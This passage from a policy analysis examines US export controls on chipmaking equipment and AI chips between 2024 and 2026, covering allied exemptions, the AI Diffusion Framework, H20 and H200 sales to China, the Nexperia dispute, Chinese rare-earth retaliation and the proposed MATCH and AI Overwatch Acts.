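The exemptions weakened one reason for allies to go further. Exporters in the 33 countries could sell most equipment to listed Chinese companies without an American licence, whether or not their own governments restricted those companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments had little to gain from restricting these sales themselves, and doing so could have hurt ASML and Tokyo Electron badly. The September waiver, by contrast, depended on matching controls but offered too small a reward to change a government's mind.

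The committee's sales figures don show whether the December exemption widened the gap, because nearly all of the 2024 sales came before it. Partial data for early 2025 show ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies slightly below their 2024 level but still above 2022. The committee could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a delay. It also reported that the Netherlands and Japan had restricted sales of some ASML and Tokyo Electron tools to particular buyers, whereas in March 2025 CSIS had found no public controls of this kind on Chinese chip companies. Both governments were therefore still moving slowly toward the American position after receiving their exemptions.

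Without the exemptions, the United States would have had to enforce its rules directly against ASML and Tokyo Electron, and the Dutch and Japanese governments might have resisted, as European governments did over the Siberian pipeline. The exemptions avoided that confrontation and probably helped keep the allies cooperating on control lists, but did not persuade them to adopt the broader American restrictions.

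The disagreement continued in 2026. In April the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some deep ultraviolet machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). He urged the administration to curb the sales. A Dutch minister has since opposed an American attempt to tighten the controls, as Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* reports.

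## Worldwide licensing of AI chips in 2025 and its reversal

China cannot buy an EUV machine without the Dutch government's consent, but no ally has similar control over finished AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and its closest competitors outside China, AMD and Intel, are also American. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to affect Nvidia's dominance. The United States can restrict the supply alone under the foreign direct product rule. Replacement chips would have to come mainly from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

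Other countries still affect whether the controls work. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, and a Chinese designer might order its own chips there through another company. BIS therefore makes foundries presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer. Distributors in Singapore or Malaysia can resell chips to China, and data centres in those countries can rent computing power to Chinese companies without any chips entering China. Many governments want American chips for their own data centres, which gives Washington something to offer in return for their help.

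### The AI Diffusion Framework

BIS tried to use that demand in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, by issuing its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world but relaxed it for favoured countries and companies. It also restricted exports of the most advanced closed AI models. According to GAO, the rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

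BIS set the limits in units of total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors can each do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so their TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of these chips.

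| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including 17 EU members, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore | About 50,000 chips per country, plus small orders and sales to authorised companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Includes China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

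A buyer in the middle group could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without the order counting toward its country's cap. Larger buyers could apply for one of two company authorisations. Companies based in the United States or one of its closest partners could get a worldwide authorisation to build data centres in the middle group, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top group and put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies based in the middle group could get a national authorisation, which let each buy the equivalent of about 320,000 chips over two years.

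Authorised companies had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff, and report to BIS. Governments could also bargain for more chips, and the White House said that a country could double its basic cap to about 100,000 by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

This offer did little to help Washington persuade other countries to adopt equipment controls, because those that supply the most important machines were already in the top group. The grouping was also inconsistent with the exemptions in the equipment rule that BIS had issued six weeks earlier. Latvia and Luxembourg were exempt from that rule but in the middle group for chips, while South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt but in the top group.

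### The case for the framework and the objections

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the aim of worldwide licensing as keeping advanced AI from hostile actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Biden officials argued that a ban on sales to China was not enough when Chinese companies could buy or rent the same chips in other countries. A worldwide licence requirement, they said, would leave smugglers fewer places to buy chips and keep the largest AI training centres in the United States and allied countries. They expected the exemption for small orders to cover most universities and ordinary businesses.

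The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The caps also divided the EU's single market, since a company could fill a data centre in Germany with chips but might reach a limit in Poland. The Polish government publicly criticised the restriction and tried to get it changed.

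Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would threaten innovation and economic growth worldwide. Oracle, which rents out computing power, opposed it just as strongly. Microsoft first said it could comply, but in February its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the caps on middle-group countries. He warned that those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones.

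All three companies had sales at stake, and the danger of backfill was smaller in 2025 than Smith suggested. Huawei still made few chips, and Chinese companies wanted them. The objection is stronger over the longer term, because data centres take years to plan and a government that doubts its future supply has a reason to support an alternative. European space agencies did so after the American satellite rules of 1999.

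### Withdrawal and separate agreements

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to replace it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

The announcement did not repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO to decide whether the press release legally counted as a rule.

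The Trump administration negotiated with governments separately instead of applying one system to all countries. During a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

Some agreements still offered access to chips in return for alignment with American rules. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. Malaysia went further in a trade agreement it signed in October, agreeing to align with unilateral American controls and to prevent its companies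 from backfilling, or supplying goods that those controls restrict.

BIS also tried to write a general replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. According to 3DTested, a technology website, the proposal tied licences to planned computing capacity and treated orders of up to 1,000 GB300 processors separately from larger ones. An American official described the proposal as an early draft, although BIS had submitted it as a final rule.

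BIS formally repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026. The same rule introduced licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and Malaysia, even though Malaysia had promised to align with American controls. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS considered the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so American cloud companies have an advantage over local ones, as they did under the framework.

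The rule also restricts chip rental, wherever the data centre is. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres working together as one system count as a single site, and that a data centre already serving such customers has 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

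The November rule affects five countries, far fewer than the framework would have, and none is in the EU. But foreign governments could not easily have predicted it. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue another rule it had not written.

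### The H20 and H200

American policy on direct sales to China changed just as often. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to avoid the limits BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told the company it now needed a licence to export the chips to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on Chinese rare earth magnets. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

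In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The Federal Register text of the rule sets several conditions:

- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
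- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send China 500,000.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

The chips must also pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is legally safer than the revenue share for the H20.

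Supporters of the sales, including Lutnick and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China would develop its own chips faster if it could not buy American ones. They wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology, one generation behind the best. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, makes the opposing case in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It cites McGuire's estimate that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between the chips China can get and those it cannot, from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

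Actual sales have been much smaller than in McGuire's scenario. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The Chinese government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

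On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The United States kept its policy of case-by-case review, so it still permitted these sales, which China restricted.

### The AI Overwatch Act

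Members of Congress from both parties wanted to make such decisions harder for a president to reverse. The House version of the AI Overwatch Act, from January 2026, followed the procedure for arms sales. FDD Action explains that the Commerce Department would have to send proposed chip licences to Congress, which would have 30 days to block them by joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to block a licence. The House version would also have ended existing licences and stopped new ones until the administration produced a national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware.

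Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Warren introduced a Senate version in April. By July it was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the act as putting Trump's existing policy into law. The act would bar exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Less advanced chips such as the H200 would still need individual licences, and the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales did not reduce American supply. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection to the act and two related measures.

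The measures gained support after Huang resigned in November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Huang denied sharing sensitive information. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a similar measure in 2025 but now said it was in favour.

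House and Senate leaders had by then agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, and a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*) that it would ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. Neither chamber had yet voted on the text. The bill also contains the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

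### Did the reversals weaken requests to allies?

Allied officials complained openly that the Diffusion Framework might keep them from buying enough chips from the United States. They did not argue that the United States was selling too many to China, and no Dutch or Japanese minister appears to have publicly cited the H20 or H200 sales as a reason to refuse further equipment controls.

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that disagreement within the Trump administration over the H20 created doubt about whether the United States was serious about restricting technology to China. Park thinks that doubt makes it harder to keep the cooperation of allies whose companies depend on Chinese customers, and wants Washington to offset some of their costs.

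The inference is plausible. The United States originally justified the equipment controls by citing the military danger of advanced computing in China. A Dutch minister will find it harder to defend lost ASML sales to parliament on those grounds while the United States approves H200 sales and takes 25% of their value. Lutnick also linked the H20 to magnets, which suggested that Washington would trade a security control for a commercial concession. An ally might wonder whether the next bargain would include the controls for which it had given up sales.

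The United States can consistently reply that if it sells chips to keep China dependent, it has even more reason to deny China the machines to make its own. The timing also suggests that the reversals did not have a large effect on allied policy. The Dutch and Japanese governments were reluctant to match the broader American restrictions before 2025, and neither repealed its equipment controls after the H20 or H200 decisions. The reversals probably gave allies a better argument for refusing new controls that they already had commercial reasons to oppose.

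A legal ban on Blackwell sales would partly answer the objection, because the president could not lift it as part of a trade deal. But the ban would last only 18 months, while ASML and Tokyo Electron might never recover the business they would give up under the MATCH Act.

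## Nexperia, Samsung and SK Hynix: allied firms caught by American rules in 2025

In August 2025 the United States withdrew the open-ended permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their factories in China. A month later it extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries, including Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The South Korean companies kept their factories supplied, but a dispute over Nexperia between the American, Dutch and Chinese governments left carmakers short of chips.

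### The 50% affiliates rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule to stop organisations on the Entity List, including Chinese chipmakers, from buying American goods through unlisted subsidiaries. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule restricted any company in which listed organisations held 50% or more, and that BIS modelled it on a Treasury rule for financial sanctions. The rule added stakes together, so it covered a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

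The rule also applied to the Dutch company Nexperia, which makes transistors and other simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI hardware. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Nexperia called the rule "too broad and too heavy-handed", according to van Gerven (2025) in *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions*.

The rule restricted what Nexperia could buy from American suppliers but left it free to sell its chips. Nexperia said it had a 60-day grace period, which would have lasted until 28 November. The United States suspended the rule on 10 November, so American restrictions cannot explain carmakers' chip shortages that autumn.

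### From The Hague to the car factories

On 30 September, the day after the American rule came out, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a law from 1952 that no minister had used before. The order let him block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production or expertise. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he rejected many news reports' claim that he had seized the company, because its managers still ran it and its exports could continue.

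On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to investigate the business. The court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

On 4 October the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports by Nexperia's Chinese sites and their subcontractors. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut the wafers into chips, then package and test the chips. More than 70% of its chips pass through China, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working but could not replace the blocked exports.

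Carmakers could not quickly replace Nexperia's chips because uncertified alternatives do not meet the same reliability standards. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo were warning of factory closures. Honda shut a plant in Mexico, as the Associated Press (2025) reported.

President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. The US Treasury secretary announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview that day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025). On 1 November China said it would allow some Nexperia exports. Chips were moving again by 7 November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a "show of goodwill". European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, according to Tan.

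Nexperia stayed divided. In February 2026 the court found that the split between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) describes how the Chinese side looked for other sources of wafers and restarted its main plant. In November the Dutch side sued Wingtech and Zhang for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech denies the claims and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors. Those managers are now looking for new investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

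Karremans had wanted to preserve a mutual dependence in which Chinese plants needed European wafers and European customers needed Chinese packaging, but the Chinese plants now need European wafers less.

### Did the American rule cause the Dutch intervention?

Karremans told parliament in an earlier letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 14 October, that he had acted without instructions from any country. He said he acted because Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a company of his own. The court had separate evidence of misconduct by Zhang, who had told Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. A timeline published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, dates the decision in principle to 25 September, four days before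 the American rule.

The timeline is weak evidence, because the Dutch government already knew the rule was coming. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes the minutes of a 12 June meeting, at which American officials told their Dutch counterparts that "it is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced." Tan adds that, according to court documents, Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption if it removed the CEO. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirms that the Netherlands had sought an exemption.

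But Karremans's order was poorly suited to getting one, because the affiliates rule depends on ownership and Wingtech still owned Nexperia. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, not the order, removed Zhang, and its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the minister's order played no role in the February ruling.

The threat of American restrictions may have mattered more through its effect on Zhang. The court found indications that he had changed Nexperia's strategy because of the coming sanctions, abandoned agreements with the economics ministry and reduced the powers of European managers. The American rule therefore probably helped cause the crisis, even if Karremans described his own motives accurately. Karremans might still have intervened without the rule, since the alleged transfers would have threatened European production anyway.

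China's export ban seems more likely to have been a response to the Dutch order than to the American rule, because it applied only to Nexperia and came four days after Karremans had informed Beijing. China later told the Dutch government to "immediately correct its mistake", according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. Tan, however, thinks the ban was probably a response to the American rule.

Dutch members of parliament mostly accepted that Karremans had grounds to act but questioned how he did it. In a debate on 4 December, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, one member complained that Karremans had not involved the European Commission. Another pointed out that production had stalled after an order meant to protect it.

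Tan argues that the case matters for AI controls because China can respond to a restriction on advanced technology by withholding simple products that allies need. He proposes that allies respond together. If China cut off Nexperia's chips, for example, they could all restrict exports of machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts to China. He accepts that the threat would work only if every ally took part. Nexperia is an imperfect example of his argument against unilateral American controls, since the Dutch government also acted without its partners. But it shows that a dispute over an American rule can hurt a country that has adopted no export controls itself.

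### Rare earths and the truce

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven of them. The requirement applied to exports to every country, so it also affected countries that had no part in the dispute. Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan because it lacked parts.

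On 9 October, ten days after the affiliates rule, China announced licence requirements for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods that contained Chinese ones. The threshold for those goods was Chinese rare earth content worth 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American de minimis threshold of 25%. China also planned to review case by case any rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or finer. It had adopted the American method of extraterritorial control and could have used it against chipmakers and toolmakers in allied countries.

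Washington then suspended the affiliates rule for one year. The rule would have covered unlisted affiliates of Chinese chipmakers. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as part of an exchange in which China suspended its October controls.

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the American deadline to 10 January 2027, and China chose the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) report that China also extended the suspension of two older measures. Global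 Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China never suspended its April licensing requirement for seven rare earths.

| Announced | Chinese measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but a separate ban on dual-use exports to military users remains |
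| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, for all destinations | Still in force |
| April 2025 | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 4 October 2025 | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites | Eased in November 2025 |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

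The truce has restrained Washington in other ways. An interagency panel approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

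### Pressure on Japan

China has restricted exports to Japan mainly in disputes over territory and Taiwan. In 2010 it held back rare earths after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Japan then paid to develop other sources, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade.

In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly threatened to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, and Toyota worried about losing access to minerals. Japan announced further controls in January 2025 anyway.

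A year later, China banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to any other buyer that might strengthen Japan's armed forces. The ban also barred companies in other countries from passing such Chinese goods on to those buyers. China imposed it after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. The ban is therefore poor evidence of how much Japan's chip controls have harmed it, but it shows that China is willing to use export restrictions to put pressure on an American ally.

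### South Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their ordinary memory in China. According to press estimates from 2023, Samsung made about 40% of its NAND storage memory at its plant in Xi'an. SK Hynix made about 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi and about 20% of its NAND in Dalian. Both companies make their high-bandwidth memory for AI processors in South Korea.

In October 2023 BIS replaced Samsung's and SK Hynix's one-year waivers from the October 2022 equipment rules with open-ended authorisations under its "validated end-user" programme. Once BIS approves a factory under this programme, suppliers can ship it agreed types of equipment without a licence for each order.

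BIS withdrew the authorisations on 29 August 2025, four days after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, visited the White House. The change was due to take effect on 31 December. BIS said the programme gave foreign chipmakers an advantage over American ones. It promised to license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

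The security case for such limits is that Chinese engineers gain skills at advanced factories and Beijing could put pressure on the factories' owners in a crisis. But memory makers have to upgrade regularly to stay competitive, so a long ban on upgrades would gradually make the factories obsolete. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC could take some of the owners' customers, and American toolmakers would lose orders.

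The South Korean government responded cautiously. Its trade ministry said the factories were important to the world's chip supply and kept negotiating with Washington. This fits the approach the South Korean specialist Wonho Yeon had recommended in *The Post-October 7 World*, a collection of essays by Allen, Yeon and colleagues. His essay's title called for "increased (but quiet)" coordination with the United States.

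At the end of December 2025, the United States approved a year's supply of equipment for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories. This spared the companies most separate applications, but they had to plan their purchases in advance and could no longer count on permission beyond the year. South Korea was not among the 33 countries exempted from the December 2024 equipment rule, so Washington could already offer it an exemption in return for matching controls, and the annual approvals gave Washington a second concession to offer.

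## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies to adopt American controls

The December 2024 equipment rule exempted exporters in 33 countries without requiring their governments to match American controls. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would make such exemptions conditional by giving the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking equipment a fixed period to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their companies. A version of the act is in the annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026.

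### How the deadline would work

The procedure is clearest in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered in April. It has four steps:

1. Within 90 days of the act becoming law, officials list "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They also list the plants in those countries that make advanced chips. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the secretary of state can add others.
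2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask supplier countries to adopt matching controls. After 120 days officials tell Congress which countries have not done so and what incentives might persuade them.
3. By day 240, officials either certify that every supplier country has matched the controls or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department extends American controls to exports from the countries on that list.

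A supplier country is any country, other than a country of concern, that produces chokepoint equipment or components, so the deadline could apply to Germany and South Korea as well as the Netherlands and Japan.

Allies would have to adopt two kinds of control. One sets a presumption of denial for sales of chokepoint equipment to any buyer in China. The other covers nearly everything a listed plant might buy. Both exempt existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix.

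Chinese companies already sell etching tools, so officials might leave the $10 million etching machine from the earlier example off the chokepoint list. An ordinary Chinese fab could then still buy it, but a listed plant could not. American content makes up 15% of the machine's value, below the current 25% threshold, but the act would cover a machine with any at all. Replacing every American part would not help the toolmaker, because the act would also cover machines containing chips that were presumably made with American technology.

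The Commerce Department could apply the controls directly, by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines, or indirectly, by restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with American components. The substitute also mentions removing existing exemptions for supplier countries. Restricting the use of components could be powerful against ASML, whose San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, supplies light sources for its lithography machines. Officials would have to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, among other components, for the chokepoint list.

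If an ally later matched all the controls, the department could lift the American ones for exports from that country. The department would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its policy, including in how it handled licence applications. This addresses a weakness of earlier agreements, under which two governments could control the same machine but make different decisions about whether to allow its sale.

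### From the March draft to the defence bill

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from late March. It was stricter than the April substitute in most respects, but both set a zero threshold for American content and would expire after five years.

| | Original bill, March 2026 | Substitute, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
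| Time for officials to list equipment and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Extension | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Equipment covered at a minimum | All immersion DUV machines, several other named tools and anything that already needs a licence for China | Tools under certain American list codes and those already subject to a presumption of denial |
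| Plants covered | Advanced chip plants, and any plant ever linked to Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker | Advanced chip plants, already restricted plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and all plants of Chinese toolmakers |

If the act became law on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 31 May under the original bill and 29 August under the substitute. An extension would move those deadlines to 29 August and 28 October, respectively. Under both versions, officials could grant an extension only if an allied government was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to match the controls.

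The substitute narrowed the list of plants considerably. The original covered any plant that a named company had ever controlled, as well as plants of companies that had a research agreement with one. The original also named tools for cobalt deposition, very cold etching and making the vertical connections in stacked memory. The substitute dropped these names, although the tools might still fall under the list codes. For lithography, the original covered immersion machines "regardless of overlay", the accuracy measure that the Dutch government had used to limit its 2023 rule. The substitute instead removed one of the performance conditions from a list code, which probably has much the same effect.

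By July, Senate leaders had added the act to their version of the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a measure on tracking chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled his support on 3 December. Five days later, the act's inclusion was still in doubt. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) from the Dutch technology news site IO+. The defence bill came out later that day with the act in it.

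McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that this text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can currently buy. That suggests the bill covers fewer machines than the March draft and controls them through their American technology. Baumgartner said it would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" from China. The House could vote within days, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

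### The case for a deadline

The sponsors mainly complain that American toolmakers have lost customers that allied companies still supply. The substitute calls for a "level global playing field". The House Select Committee's figures on sales to restricted Chinese companies support the sponsors' complaint.

The act would equalise treatment mainly by restricting allied companies. American toolmakers would not recover their lost sales and could lose more, because the Commerce Department would have to tighten its own controls by the same deadline. They would benefit because allied competitors could no longer fund research with revenue from China. The substitute states that it does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies' rules do not match in practice.

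*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues for rallying partners on the grounds that the equipment is critical to China's military ambitions. The Act's sponsors are also worried about Chinese toolmakers, which can build competing machines with imported components. Both House texts would therefore restrict sales to these toolmakers as well as to chip plants.

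The Trump administration had already endorsed much of this approach. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, said allies should follow American controls and not backfill. If they backfilled, the United States should use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs (import duties imposed on a country because of its dealings with another). The plan favoured plurilateral controls over relying only on multilateral bodies and proposed new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

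However, the plan set no deadline and let the administration decide whether to use these tools. That autumn, the administration suspended the affiliates rule as part of its truce with China. The act would remove much of this discretion, so an ally could not wait for the administration to lose interest or drop the demand in a deal. A deadline could also help an allied minister who privately favours tighter controls, because the country's companies would face them even if the country refused to adopt them.

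Under the act, a country that adopted nine-tenths of the controls would still be listed as not matching them, along with countries that had adopted none. The Commerce Department would have some discretion in applying its rules, but an ally that could not meet every demand might see little reason to make expensive concessions.

Another drawback is that the long notice period gives China time to stockpile equipment. The substitute would require officials to report how they were preventing this during an extension, but the ordinary 240 days carry the same risk, as China's purchases before the 2023 Dutch controls showed. Toolmakers can produce only a limited number of large machines in eight months, but Chinese buyers could also stock up on spare parts.

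### Could the Netherlands and Japan comply?

The Dutch government could adopt the countrywide controls fairly easily. It could add machines to its national list by regulation, as it did in 2023, and then refuse licences for China. The controls on listed plants are a bigger legal problem, because neither Dutch nor Japanese law gives the government a general power to stop all exports to a particular chip factory.

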